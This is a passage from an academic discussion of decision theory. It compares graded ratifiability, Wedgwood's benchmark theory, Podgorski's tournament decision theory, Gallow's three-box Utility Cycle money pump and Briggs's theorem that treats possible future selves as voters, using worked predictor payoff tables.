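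### Doubts about the rule for two options

Some of the rule's verdicts are less welcome. Wedgwood, who accepts an equivalent rule for two options, describes a predictor who fills two boxes. If she foresaw Left, she put $100 in the left box and $120 in the right. If she foresaw Right, she put $1,000 in the left box and $500 in the right. Someone who takes Left expects to miss out on $20, and someone who takes Right expects to miss out on $500, so the rule selects Left. Yet people who take Right nearly always leave with $500, and people who take Left with $100. Wedgwood regards taking Right as another attempt to manage the news, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

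A variant of Egan's psychopath button raises a different doubt. Suppose refraining is worth 0 to Paul, while pressing is worth −90 if he is a psychopath, because he dies, and 10 if he is not. If he presses, he expects to be 90 worse off than if he had refrained. If he refrains, he expects to be 10 worse off than if he had pressed, so the rule favours refraining. Schwarz's *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* raises the 10 to 100. The rule now favours pressing, although Paul, if he pressed, would be just as sure as before that he would die. If that was the reason not to press in the first case, the size of a prize he almost certainly won't get should make no difference.

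*Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (Spencer 2023) argues that graded ratifiability also conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose their best option. A problem from *Tournament Decision Theory* illustrates the conflict. A predictor put $10,000 in box A if she foresaw that the agent would take A. If she foresaw B, she put $1,000 in box B and paid a million dollars into the agent's bank account. Someone who takes B can be practically certain that B is the better box. But the rule forbids B, because B is better by only $1,000 if the predictor foresaw B, while A is better by $10,000 if she foresaw A.

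Podgorski offers an amendment for people who dislike this result. If both options are ratifiable, both are permissible, and the agent compares degrees only when neither is ratifiable. This removes the conflict with the platitude in the bank-account case, but it would also permit Pruss to pay his pointless fee.

### Adding up the perspectives

Pruss could not see how to extend the rule to three options. Podgorski tests two natural ways to do so by adding a third city, Babylon, to the asymmetric Damascus case. Death's more sadistic brother lives there and will torture and kill the traveller. If the appointment book names Babylon, Death leaves the killing to his brother and takes a holiday in Aleppo.

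| City chosen | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus | Book names Babylon | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | 100 | 1300 |
| Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 2000 |
| Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1500 |

Because the predictions are almost never wrong, each city's column also gives the value of all three cities to someone who has learned only that they chose that city.

Rearranging Barnett's inequality shows that X has the higher degree exactly when U_X(X) + U_Y(X) is greater than U_X(Y) + U_Y(Y), so with two options the rule amounts to adding up each option's value from both perspectives. Without Babylon, Aleppo totals 1200 and Damascus 1000. With Babylon, Damascus's total is 700 higher than Aleppo's, because someone who had chosen Babylon would value Damascus at 1000 and Aleppo at only 100. But no sensible traveller would choose Babylon, so this result is a good reason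 to reject the sum rule, which Podgorski knows of nobody defending.

### Scoring against a benchmark

Wedgwood's benchmark theory is a more serious proposal. He takes its guiding idea from *The Lord of the Rings*, where Gandalf tells Frodo that people can't choose the times they live in, only what to do in them. In Wedgwood's theory, the times correspond to the state. The agent can't change the state, so whether it is pleasant or nasty is irrelevant to the choice. The choice depends on how the options compare within each state.

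The agent therefore works out the average payoff of all the options in each state, which is the benchmark for that state, and subtracts it from each option's payoff there. The agent then weights these differences by the probability of the state given the option:

score of X = Σ P(K | X) × (payoff of X in K − average payoff in K)

The score equals U_X(X) minus the average worth of all the options from the X-perspective. With two options, the score is half the degree of ratifiability, so the theory agrees with Barnett's rule. In the asymmetric Damascus case, the benchmark is 550 from either perspective. Aleppo falls 450 short of it and Damascus 550 short.

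Adding the sadistic brother still leaves Aleppo ahead of Damascus. All three benchmarks drop to 200, and Aleppo falls 100 short while Damascus falls 200 short. Podgorski then changes the outcome in which the book names Aleppo and the traveller heads for Babylon. Death's sister, who is travelling from Babylon to Aleppo, now catches the traveller on the road and delivers them to Death, which makes the outcome worth 100 instead of −500.

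| City chosen | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus | Book names Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | 100 |
| Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| Average | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Aleppo now falls 300 short of its benchmark, Damascus 200 short and Babylon 700 short, so the traveller should go to Damascus. Babylon is still a hopeless choice, and Damascus has a higher payoff in every state. But including Babylon lowers the Damascus benchmark by 350 and the Aleppo benchmark by only 150.

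Adding a duplicate option can cause the same problem. Suppose there are two equally good roads to Damascus, and the book names only cities. The averages are then 700 if the book names Aleppo and about 367 if it names Damascus. Staying falls 600 short of the first average, and taking either road falls about 367 short of the second, so adding the second road creates a reason to ride to Damascus.

The benchmark could instead be the best payoff in each state. The score then measures regret, and Aleppo wins again in the case of the sister, with a regret of 900 against 1100. Wedgwood considers this benchmark and rejects it because it treats two options as equal whenever each is best from its own perspective, even if one is best by a little and the other by a lot. Regret also fails in Podgorski's next case, which has the structure of a three-option smoking problem that Egan credits to Anil Gupta.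 Death's extended family is holding a reunion in Babylon. If Death goes there too, a relative will catch the traveller in any city. A traveller who goes to Babylon dies there whichever city the book names, which is slightly worse than dying elsewhere.

| City chosen | Book names Aleppo | Book names Damascus | Book names Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1000 | 0 | −1 |
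| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is never better than the other cities and is sometimes much worse. Yet someone who has chosen Babylon expects to do equally badly in every city, so Babylon meets its benchmark and scores 0. Aleppo scores about −266 and Damascus about −366. Benchmark theory therefore requires the traveller to go to Babylon, and a regret score gives the same result.

In that case Babylon ties with the others in one state. Schwarz gives an example in which the winning option is worse than another in every state. The agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that a duplicate twin in another room will make the same choice.

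| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Average | $40 | $30 | $100 |

Benchmark theory scores red at −35, green at −30 and neither at −40, so it selects green. The agent knows for certain that pressing neither brings $60 and that pressing green brings less.

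### Leaving hopeless options out of the count

Wedgwood anticipated this kind of problem. People always have countless dreadful options, such as giving all their money to the politician they most despise, and including these in the average would shift the benchmark. He therefore proposes that the agent discard every option they are virtually certain never to choose, and every dominated option, before taking averages. Dominance here includes *weak* dominance, where one option is never worse than another and is better in at least one state. This removes Babylon from all three cases and green from Schwarz's.

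He denies that the exclusion is arbitrary. A dominated option loses a pairwise comparison with the option that dominates it, whatever the benchmark and the probabilities, as long as no probability is zero. He also sketches a more elaborate procedure. The agent uses the average of each subset of the remaining options as a benchmark, discards any option that loses on every benchmark, and repeats this until no more options are discarded.

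Neither version of the exclusion convinces Wedgwood's critics. An evidentialist could add the same rule and take M in Newcomb's problem, since M dominates L. Podgorski thinks Wedgwood has things backwards, and that we may ignore insane options in ordinary deliberation because we expect that including them would change nothing. If a theory ranks the dominated option highest whenever the agent includes it, discarding that option needs a different justification.

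Discarding *weakly* dominated options is even harder to justify, and it fits poorly with game theory. Suppose two people each name X or Y, and each wins a prize if and only if both name X. Naming Y is weakly dominated, but if each is certain that the other will name Y, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists therefore count both naming Y as an equilibrium. Wedgwood's proviso about zero probabilities explains why they should, because X and Y are equally good to someone certain that the other person will name Y.

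The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that a critic can restore the original problem with a small change. In the reunion case, suppose dying in Babylon when the book names Babylon is worth −0.99999999999 instead of −1. Nothing now dominates Babylon, so it stays in the count and wins again. This tiny improvement turns Babylon from an option the traveller must not even consider into one the traveller must choose. This seems to me the most damaging objection, since no adjustment to the definition of dominance will remove it.

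Wedgwood is less troubled by violations of IIA in general. He argues that an agent with options X and Y is in a different situation from one who also has Z, so it is no surprise that what they should do can differ. He accepts the weaker principle that, within a single situation, an agent who considers only some of the options should rank them as an agent who considers all of them would. Benchmark theory satisfies this principle because the benchmarks stay fixed. Schwarz agrees that IIA need not always hold, but thinks Wedgwood's reply misses the point, because the problem is with particular cases where the extra option clearly shouldn't matter.

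Another response is to accept that a dominated option is sometimes the right choice. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, revises CDT so that agents count the news that their act would improve things and ignore news about how good things already are. Adding a duplicate option never changes his theory's verdicts, and an option that wins every pairwise choice also wins on the full menu. In unusual cases the theory favours a dominated option, which Gallow counts as a virtue because he thinks choosing such an option can look rational in those cases.

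### Why no other formula will do

The sum rule and benchmark theory both give each option a single overall value, and Podgorski proves that any theory of this kind faces the same trouble. Suppose that a theory works out the overall values from the table of perspectives. Suppose also that the ranking of X and Y depends only on four entries, U_X(X), U_X(Y), U_Y(X) and U_Y(Y), so that a third option cannot disturb it. This is a version of IIA. Now take three options with these entries:

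| | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having learned only that they chose A | p | r | p |
| Having learned only that they chose B | q | s | u |
| Having learned only that they chose C | p | t | p |

All four entries for A and C are p, so swapping the two options changes nothing and they must have the same overall value. A must therefore compare with B exactly as C does. The comparison of A with B can depend only on p, s, r and q, and the comparison of C with B only on p, s, t and u. These comparisons must agree whatever numbers r, q, t and u are, so the result can depend only on p and s, the news values of the options.

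A theory that meets both assumptions must therefore compare options by V alone. Apart from odd theories, such as one that ranks all options equally, the only theory that does this is EDT, which takes L in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who wants to take M has to give up either this version of IIA or the assumption that each option has an overall value.

### Choosing by tournament

Podgorski gives up overall values. In his tournament decision theory, the options meet in pairs, as teams do in a round-robin competition. Each match consists of two games, one on each side's home ground, and the officials add up the scores. The two home grounds correspond to the two perspectives, and the margin of X over Y is

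U_X(X) − U_X(Y) + U_Y(X) − U_Y(Y)

X defeats Y if the margin is positive, and they tie if it is zero. This is Barnett's rule again, applied to one pair at a time. The agent then ignores the sizes of the margins and considers only which options defeat which. The permissible options are those in the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members each defeat every option outside it. If one option defeats all the others, it is the only member.

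These are the margins in the three Babylon cases:

| | Aleppo over Damascus | Aleppo over Babylon | Damascus over Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic brother | 200 | 1200 | 2000 |
| Sister on the road | 200 | 600 | 2000 |
| Family reunion | 200 | 101 | 1 |

Aleppo defeats both rivals every time, so the traveller should stay. These results don't change if Babylon is made better by a mosquito bite in the reunion case. In Ahmed's case, the theory also permits only the coin toss, since the toss defeats each city by 498 and the cities tie.

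It also copes with a puzzle that Pruss raised for the rule of choosing the best ratifiable option. Box A holds $100 if the predictor foresaw A, $150 if she foresaw B and nothing if she foresaw C. Box B holds $140, $90 and nothing in the same cases, and box C holds $1 if she foresaw C and is otherwise empty. Only C is ratifiable, but Pruss argues that C can't be the right choice. Suppose we lower the contents of A to $51 and those of B to $50 whenever the predictor foresaw A or B. A is now ratifiable and clearly better than C. If C had been the right choice originally, making the other options worse could not have changed that. In a tournament with the original amounts, A defeats B by 20 and C by 99, so A is the only permissible choice.

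Podgorski uses the top cycle mainly as an illustration. Social choice theorists have studied several stricter rules, all of which pick winners from within the top cycle, and he leaves open which is best.

### Which violations are tolerable

Everyone accepts that a new option can make an old one impermissible by being better than it. According to Podgorski, the Babylon results are so bad because adding a hopeless option makes the required city forbidden and the forbidden city required. This can't happen in tournament theory. If a new option is impermissible, it lies outside the top cycle, so every member of the top cycle defeats it and the top cycle doesn't change. The theory also never requires a dominated option. The option that dominates it defeats it, and a top cycle that contains the loser of a match always contains the winner, so the dominated option is never the only permissible one.

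However, adding a permissible option can make a forbidden one permissible. Podgorski's example comes from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. A perfectly reliable demon has filled three crates according to his prediction.

| | Demon foresaw A | Demon foresaw B | Demon foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate A | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate B | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| Crate C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without C, the theory forbids A, because B defeats it by 1. But C defeats B by 1, and A defeats C by 1000. The three options defeat each other in a circle, so all of them are permissible. Podgorski is comfortable with this result. B is better than A in one state and never worse, but someone who compares only B and C expects to do better with C, and someone who compares only C and A expects to do better with A. No option seems clearly best, so it is reasonable not to insist on any of them. The causal theories that require ratifiability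 permit at most C, which yields nothing.

Schwarz's button case suggests that tournament theory can do worse than this, although Podgorski claims that this is about as bad as things get for it. Pressing red defeats pressing neither by 85, pressing neither defeats pressing green by 80, and pressing green defeats pressing red by 20, so the theory permits all three. In the crates case, the newly permitted option is the one that makes people rich, but someone who presses green expects to get nothing and could have had $60 for certain. Tournament theory only permits this choice, whereas benchmark theory requires it, but permitting it still violates dominance. The violation occurs because tournament theory treats a defeat by dominance like any other defeat, so green's win over red and red's win over neither are enough to cancel green's loss to neither.

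## Three boxes whose pairwise preferences form a cycle

When three options defeat each other in a cycle, tournament theory permits all of them. Such cycles can seem like a reason not to revise CDT. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed argues that if the intuitions against CDT's verdicts in cases like Egan's are correct, then preferences in a further case must be intransitive, meaning that the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but does not prefer X to Z. Ahmed finds this untenable and concludes that CDT stands.

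Gallow's Utility Cycle undermines this defence, because it also produces a cycle, which follows from a part of CDT that the revisers keep. Gallow calls this part Minimal CDT. It applies only to choices between two options, and only when both perspectives agree. If X has a higher causal utility than Y from both the X-perspective and the Y-perspective, the agent must choose X. Minimal CDT requires M in Newcomb's problem but gives no verdict in Death in Damascus, where the two perspectives disagree. Wedgwood, Barnett, Podgorski, Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce all accept Minimal CDT, so the case is a problem for all their theories.

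### The boxes and their values

An agent may take one of three boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor has guessed which one. She put $100 in the box after the one she guessed and a bill for $100 in the box before it, in the order A, B, C and back to A. If she guessed A, for example, B holds the $100 and C holds the bill. Whoever takes the box with the bill must pay it.

| | Predictor guessed A | Predictor guessed B | Predictor guessed C |
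|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Whichever box the agent takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor guessed it and a 10% chance of each other guess. Let a, b and c be the agent's option probabilities, which add up to 1. The probability that she guessed A is then 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1c, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.7a, and the other two guesses work the same way. Box A pays 100 if she guessed C and costs 100 if she guessed B, so

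U(A) = 100(0.1 + 0.7c) − 100(0.1 + 0.7b) = 70(c − b)

and by the same steps

U(B) = 70(a − c)

U(C) = 70(b − a)

If the agent is most likely to take A, and more likely to take B than C, then B has the highest utility. If the agent is most likely to take B, and more likely to take C than A, then C has the highest utility. The three boxes tie only when the agent is equally likely to take each, in which case each is worth 0. The news value of every box is also 0, so EDT permits any of them.

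If C is removed, the agent can no longer take it, so c is 0 and b is 1 − a, which gives U(A) = 70a − 70 and U(B) = 70a. U(B) is therefore $70 higher than U(A) for any value of a. Similarly, U(C) is $70 higher than U(B) if A is removed, and U(A) is $70 higher than U(C) if B is removed. Minimal CDT therefore requires the agent to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

Even when C is unavailable, there is a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly guessed C. B pays $100 more than A if she guessed A or B, and $200 less if she guessed C, so B's average advantage is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70. Since B does not dominate A, a causal theorist who accepts dominance but not Minimal CDT need not prefer B to A here. But if the predictor never errs, dominance alone produces the cycle, because she cannot have guessed C when only A and B are available, and B pays $100 more whether she guessed A or B.

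### The conflict with IIA, and with choosing in stages

Suppose a theory permits the agent to take A when all three boxes are available. Minimal CDT forbids A when B is the only alternative, so adding C makes a forbidden option permissible. If the theory permits B instead, adding A to a choice between B and C has the same effect. If it permits C, adding B to a choice between C and A does. So if any box is permissible when all three are available, Minimal CDT appears to violate IIA.

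The second conflict concerns the condition on staged choices that the diner's menu illustrated. Gallow calls it normal-form extensive-form equivalence, because a normal-form decision offers all the options at once and an extensive-form decision offers them in stages. Under the restrictions already described, if an agent may decline X when choosing among X, Y and Z at once, the agent may also decline X when the alternative is a later choice between Y and Z. The condition is weaker than a full equivalence because it only derives permissions in staged choices from permissions in single ones, not the reverse.

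Suppose the agent is first offered A and, if they decline it, chooses between B and C. An agent who accepts Minimal CDT, and knows that they will still accept it later, foresees that they would choose C over B. Their first choice is therefore between A and C, and they take A. If B is offered first instead, the agent foresees that they would choose A over C, so their first choice is between B and A, and they take B. The same reasoning applies to C, so the agent takes whichever box is offered first.

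On the full menu, B is either permissible or not. If it is, the agent may decline A there, and by the equivalence condition may also decline A when A comes first, which minimal CDT forbids. If B is not permissible, the agent may decline B there, and by the same condition may also decline B when B comes first, which minimal CDT also forbids.

### Paying $60 for a box that was free

Gallow next shows how these preferences can lose the agent money. The agent now sends an assistant to fetch a box, and the predictor guesses which box the assistant will finally take. The agent asks for A, but before leaving, the assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, adding that C is no longer available and that this decision is final. Sticking with A is worth 70a − 70, and paying for B is worth 70a − 60. B looks $70 better and costs $60, so Minimal CDT requires the agent to pay for a box they could have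 asked for at the start for free.

Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help the agent. They know that the assistant will offer to switch A for B, B for C or C for A, and that they will pay to switch no matter which box they name first. The box they end up with holds nothing in 80% of cases, $100 in 10% and a bill for $100 in 10%, so it is worth zero on average. After paying the assistant, the agent loses $60 a round on average.

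The table compares three courses of action.

| | Predictor guessed A | Predictor guessed B | Predictor guessed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for A and refuse the offer | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Ask for A and pay to switch to B | 40 | −60 | −160 |
| Ask for B and refuse the offer | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The first two rows show why the agent pays. Nine times out of ten, the predictor guessed A or B, and switching leaves the agent $40 better off than sticking. Otherwise, switching leaves them $260 worse off, so the average advantage of switching is $10. But the third row is $60 better than the second in every column.

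When people who take M in Newcomb's problem end up poorer than people who take L, causal theorists' standard reply is that those who take L usually have more money available to them, and that it is not irrational to be offered less. Part of this reply applies here. People who pay for B have usually been predicted to take B, in which case A contains a bill for $100, so sticking with A would have cost them even more. But the reply doesn't explain why they are poorer than people who ask for B and keep it. Both groups leave with the same box, and its contents are equally likely to be good or bad. Gallow adds that someone indifferent between the boxes in every pair would never pay and would break even on average.

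The loss can occur without an assistant. Suppose the agent faces the staged choice in which A comes first, but can pay $60 to face the one in which B comes first. They will take A if they don't pay and B if they do. B still looks $70 better, so they pay to have the same three boxes offered in a different order. An evidentialist would not pay, and could decline A and then take B for free.

This differs from the usual way of exploiting someone with cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's (2022) example, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. That person has all three preferences at once. Plain CDT ranks the boxes on any one menu by a single number, so that ranking is never cyclic. The cycle appears only when we combine its rankings from three different menus, and the agent loses money because the menu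 changes after the first request.

The loss counts against CDT if the reasoning behind two-boxing also applies to series of choices. The simplest case for taking both boxes relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act that she knows will leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for series of choices. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* summarises his argument. The agent who pays for B violates the extended principle, because asking for B and refusing the offer would certainly bring $60 more. A causal theorist who accepts the loss therefore has to explain why the principle applies to single choices but not to series.

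### Rejecting IIA, or permitting no box

Wedgwood and Barnett both respond by rejecting IIA, and their theories give clear verdicts here. The three payoffs in each column of the first table add up to zero, so each box scores 0 against Wedgwood's benchmark and all three are permissible. If C is missing, the benchmarks change, and B scores 35 to A's −35. In a tournament, B defeats A by 140, C defeats B, and A defeats C. Podgorski notes that every standard way of picking winners treats a cycle of three as a three-way tie, so using a stricter rule than the top cycle would not change the result.

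He can also say that B still defeats A by 140 after C is added, because that margin depends only on four numbers, none of which involves taking C. Adding C changes only whether losing to B makes A impermissible. That seems a reasonable position when the options are symmetrical and every option loses to another. But rejecting IIA does not stop the agent from paying the $60, because only two boxes are left at that point.

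Another response is that no box is permissible when all three are available. According to Gallow, Harper said this about similar decisions in 1986. A strict requirement of ratifiability implies it, because whichever box the agent settles on, the next one looks $70 better. The response also respects IIA, since no forbidden option becomes permissible. But if somebody offers A first and the other two boxes afterwards, the dilemma disappears and Minimal CDT requires A. It is hard to see why the order of the offers should make this difference when the agent knows exactly what will follow. The $60 loss also remains.

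### When a smaller choice is part of a larger one

Gallow keeps both IIA and Minimal CDT by denying that the choice between A and B is part of the choice among A, B and C. He begins with a version of an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at the boss's house is offered soda or beer and asks for soda, so as not to seem a drunkard. If the boss also offers whiskey, the guest asks for beer, so as not to seem too strait-laced or too intemperate. This doesn't violate IIA in any worrying sense, because the whiskey changes what each drink would suggest about the guest, and the guest cares about that.

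Whether an added option is irrelevant depends on whether one decision is a *subdecision* of another. On what Gallow calls the Simple View, this holds exactly when each of its options has the same payoff in each state in both decisions, and each state has the same probability given each of those options in both decisions. The guest's two decisions do not meet the first condition, so IIA does not apply to them. The choice between A and B meets both conditions, so on the Simple View it is a subdecision of Utility Cycle and Minimal CDT violates IIA.

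A causal theorist might therefore add a third test based on option probabilities, since these affect causal utility. Gallow considers requiring the agent to be equally likely to take A in both decisions, and equally likely to take B. But when A and B are the only options, their probabilities add up to 1, so they can match only if the agent gives C zero probability on the larger menu. If agents always give every available option some probability, no smaller menu would ever be a subdecision of a larger one, and IIA would be true only because it never applied.

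He also considers requiring each state to have the same overall probability in both decisions. IIA would still apply in some cases, but the requirement has an odd consequence. In most problems with a predictor, the agent's probabilities for the predictor's guess change as the agent deliberates. Since every decision counts as a subdecision of itself, a decision whose states have new probabilities would not be the same decision. Agents could get out of a decision merely by thinking about it, and their deliberation would be wasted because they would no longer face that decision when they finished.

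Counting only the probabilities at the start of deliberation would avoid the odd consequence, but the agent's first guess about their own behaviour would then determine whether IIA applies. Plain CDT's dependence on such guesses was already hard to accept in Death in Damascus.

Gallow's own test uses pairwise rational preferences, which are the preferences it would be rational to have if the agent had to choose between just two of the options. On his view, No New Cycles, a smaller decision is a subdecision of a larger one only if the new options do not form a cycle of these preferences with the old ones. With only A and B available, the agent has a reason to prefer B to A and no reason to prefer A to B. Adding C gives the agent a reason to prefer A to B, because A is preferable to C and C is preferable to B. So C is relevant, and neither IIA nor the condition on staged choices applies to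 Utility Cycle.

No New Cycles correctly allows C to matter here while making Babylon irrelevant in Podgorski's case of the sadistic brother, because Babylon loses to both of the other cities and forms no cycle with them. A simpler explanation of why C matters would be that the agent might end up choosing C, and from the C-perspective A is worth 70 and B is worth −70. But that explanation would also make Babylon relevant.

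To show that Minimal CDT is consistent with the restricted conditions, Gallow needs only one theory that implies Minimal CDT and satisfies them all. He uses his own, on which the agent ranks the options by pairwise preferences and ignores a preference only if it would complete a cycle. If an option is impermissible on the smaller menu, the agent must prefer some other option to it. Adding an option that forms no cycle does not make the agent ignore that preference, so the first option remains impermissible. The proof works even if the theory is implausible, so it shows that a causal theorist can consistently hold all these conditions, but not that anyone should restrict them in this way.

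### How much is left of IIA

Gallow objects that matching option probabilities would leave IIA without any force. The same objection could be raised against No New Cycles, but he gives a case where the restricted condition still rules something out. Boxes F and F* are duplicates. If the predictor foresaw either, she put $50 in both and left box G empty. If she foresaw G, she put $60 in G and left F and F* empty. She is right 80% of the time.

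Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to take F, F* or G. The probability that the predictor foresaw F or F* is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6, so F is worth 30 and G is worth 24, and plain CDT permits F. Without F*, the agent starts out equally likely to take F or G. F is worth 25 and G is worth 30, so plain CDT forbids F. Adding the duplicate creates no cycle, because the agent is indifferent between F and F* and prefers G to both. The restricted IIA therefore applies, and plain CDT violates it.

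The restricted condition also rules out the reversal that Death's sister causes in benchmark theory when dominated options count. Aleppo beats Damascus and both beat Babylon, so adding Babylon creates no cycle and the condition applies. Gallow's restricted condition is much weaker than a ban on all effects of added options, but it still rules out reversals caused by hopeless options, the cases that made IIA attractive.

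The restricted IIA is less satisfactory in Schwarz's button case, where adding the red button to the other two options creates a cycle. It then does not forbid an agent to press green, even though pressing neither button dominates pressing green. Excluding that choice requires dominance as a separate condition.

Another difficulty is who decides which pairwise preferences are rational. Under EDT the preferences never form a cycle, because V gives every option a single value that does not depend on the alternatives, so an evidentialist must satisfy IIA on the Simple View. A theory that generates more cycles is tested in fewer cases. Gallow can answer that only rational preferences count, so nobody can escape IIA merely by having confused preferences. But a critic of Minimal CDT doubts that the preferences it recommends in Utility Cycle are rational. Someone who already accepts Minimal CDT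 can sensibly interpret IIA as No New Cycles, but this interpretation gives the critic little reason to change their mind.

The three perspectives also resemble three voters. From the A-perspective the order is B, A, C, from the B-perspective it is C, B, A, and from the C-perspective it is A, C, B. A majority prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is the voting paradox Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Briggs's theorem uses this resemblance.

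### A tragedy of the commons among one's own selves

Gallow acknowledges that no account of subdecisions prevents the agent from paying $60. The first of his two replies is that evidentialists fare predictably worse than causal theorists in some other staged problems. This shows at most that both sides have the same trouble.

He thinks the second reply, his comparison with herders who overgraze a common pasture, is more convincing. The ruin of the pasture doesn't show that each herder chose irrationally. The agent who asks for a box and the same agent a moment later, considering the assistant's offer, are like separate people who cannot coordinate. Each may choose rationally even though the agent ends up $60 poorer than necessary. Arntzenius, John Hawthorne and Elga defended a view of this kind in 2004.

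The comparison explains why a causal theorist might apply dominance to single choices but not to series of choices. The agent never chooses among the three courses of action in the last table. When they name a box, they cannot also settle whether they will pay to change it, and by the time the offer comes, it is too late to ask for B at the start. An agent who could bind themselves would ask for B, refuse the offer and lose nothing.

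The comparison is also weaker because herders compete, and each one's gain is partly the others' loss. The agent's earlier and later selves share the same money, desires and information, and both can see that paying will leave them poorer than asking for B and keeping it. An evidentialist in the same position isn't tempted to pay, and so needs no power to commit. The example alone cannot settle whether to blame the loss on the inability to commit, as Gallow would, or on the theory that makes commitment necessary, as a critic would.

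Some philosophers reject the picture of separate selves and hold that rational agents should, other things being equal, carry out the plan they judged best at the start. On that view, the agent would plan to ask for B and refuse the offer, and then do so. Gallow observes that causal and evidential theorists can each accept or deny this requirement. Only those who deny it are open to this kind of loss.

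Causal theorists who adopt the commons defence also lose an argument against EDT. Ian Wells has attacked EDT with a multi-stage problem in which evidentialists predictably make less money than causal theorists. But in the problem where the agent can pay to change the order of the boxes, someone who follows Minimal CDT makes $60 less than an evidentialist who declines A and takes B, whatever the predictor guessed. If a predictable loss over several stages refutes a theory, it refutes Minimal CDT too.

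## Briggs's theorem, with an agent's future selves as voters

The cycle in Gallow's case comes from comparing CDT's verdicts on three different menus. Rachael Briggs derives a cycle from a single menu in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010). The paper starts from the fact that EDT, CDT and benchmark theory each have counterexamples that the other two avoid. EDT seems wrong about medical versions of Newcomb's problem, such as the smoking lesion, CDT about Egan's cases, and benchmark theory about certain others. Briggs argues that such counterexamples are unavoidable because a decision rule is a kind of voting rule, with the agent's possible future selves as the voters, and no voting rule can do everything we want of one.

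### Options as candidates, selves as voters

Each option is a candidate and also supplies one voter, the self the agent would become by choosing it. The A-self has learned only that they chose A, so their ballot is the A-perspective. All the selves want the same things and differ only in what they learn about the state from their own choice.

In Newcomb's problem, both voters rank M above L. In Death in Damascus, each of the two voters votes for the city the other chose. In Gallow's three-box problem, if the agent takes A, B has an 80% chance of holding $100 and a 10% chance of holding a bill for $100, so the A-self values B at 70. The other entries are calculated the same way.

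| | Worth of A | Worth of B | Worth of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-self | 0 | 70 | −70 | B, A, C |
| B-self | −70 | 0 | 70 | C, B, A |
| C-self | 70 | −70 | 0 | A, C, B |

### Pareto and Self-Sovereignty

Briggs asks two things of a decision rule. The statements here, and the proof that follows, are a reconstruction in terms of the perspectives.

*Pareto*: if every self ranks X above Y, the theory must rank X above Y.

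*Self-Sovereignty*: how the theory ranks X and Y depends only on the ballots of the X-self and the Y-self.

Economists use the name Pareto for the same requirement on societies, that a unanimous preference should prevail. The reasoning for a single agent is that if they will think X better than Y whatever they choose, they may as well think so now. With only two options, Pareto is the same as Gallow's Minimal CDT. Pareto also implies dominance, because if X has a better outcome than Y in every state, then every self ranks X above Y.

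The motivation for Self-Sovereignty comes from Jeffrey's advice to choose on behalf of the person you expect to be after choosing. An agent who chooses X or Y will become the X-self or the Y-self. A third self has evidence that neither of them will ever have, so it is hard to see why its opinion should affect how X compares with Y.

Self-Sovereignty restricts whose ballots count but not what the theory may read from them, so it differs from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, though the two are easy to confuse. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* illustrates the difference by adding a third option to Paul's choice about the psychopath button, worth −210 if Paul is a psychopath and −10 if he is not. Pressing is still worth −90 in the first case and 10 in the second, and refraining is worth 0 in both. The self who presses is sure of being a psychopath and sees an average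 payoff of −100, so pressing scores +10. The self who refrains sees an average of 0, so refraining scores 0. Benchmark theory now favours pressing, whereas without the third option it favoured refraining. The third option changed the verdict through its payoffs on the other two selves' ballots, which Self-Sovereignty allows, and the third self's own ballot played no part.

### The proof

In the election in the table, the A-self and the B-self both rank B above A, but the C-self disagrees.

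Now suppose the predictor tends to mistake people who take C for people who take A, so that if the agent takes C there is an 80% chance that she guessed A and a 10% chance of each other guess. The payoffs and her record with people who take A or B stay the same. Only the C-self's ballot changes. It becomes 0, 70, −70, the same as the A-self's, so every self now ranks B above A. By Pareto, the theory must rank B above A in the changed case. But the A-self and the B-self vote exactly as they did before, so by Self-Sovereignty the theory must also rank B above A in the original case.

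The same steps work for the other two pairs. If the predictor mistakes A-takers for B-takers, every self ranks C above B, so C must be above B in the original case. If she mistakes B-takers for C-takers, every self ranks A above C, so A must be above C in the original case.

The theory therefore has to put B above A, C above B, and A above C, and no ranking does that.

The argument also assumes that the theory covers all four of these cases and that it must rank the options on a menu without cycles. The first assumption is hard to reject, since each case is a coherent description of a box game, and the predictor need not be especially good. If she is right with probability r and her errors fall evenly on the other two boxes, the 70s in the table become 150r − 50. With r at 40% they shrink to 10 and the rankings stay the same. Someone could object to the second assumption on the grounds that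 an agent needs to know only which options are permissible. But if X rules out Y whenever the X-self and the Y-self both prefer X, then B rules out A, C rules out B and A rules out C. The agent then has no permissible box, which is the dilemma that Harper accepted.

### What each theory gives up

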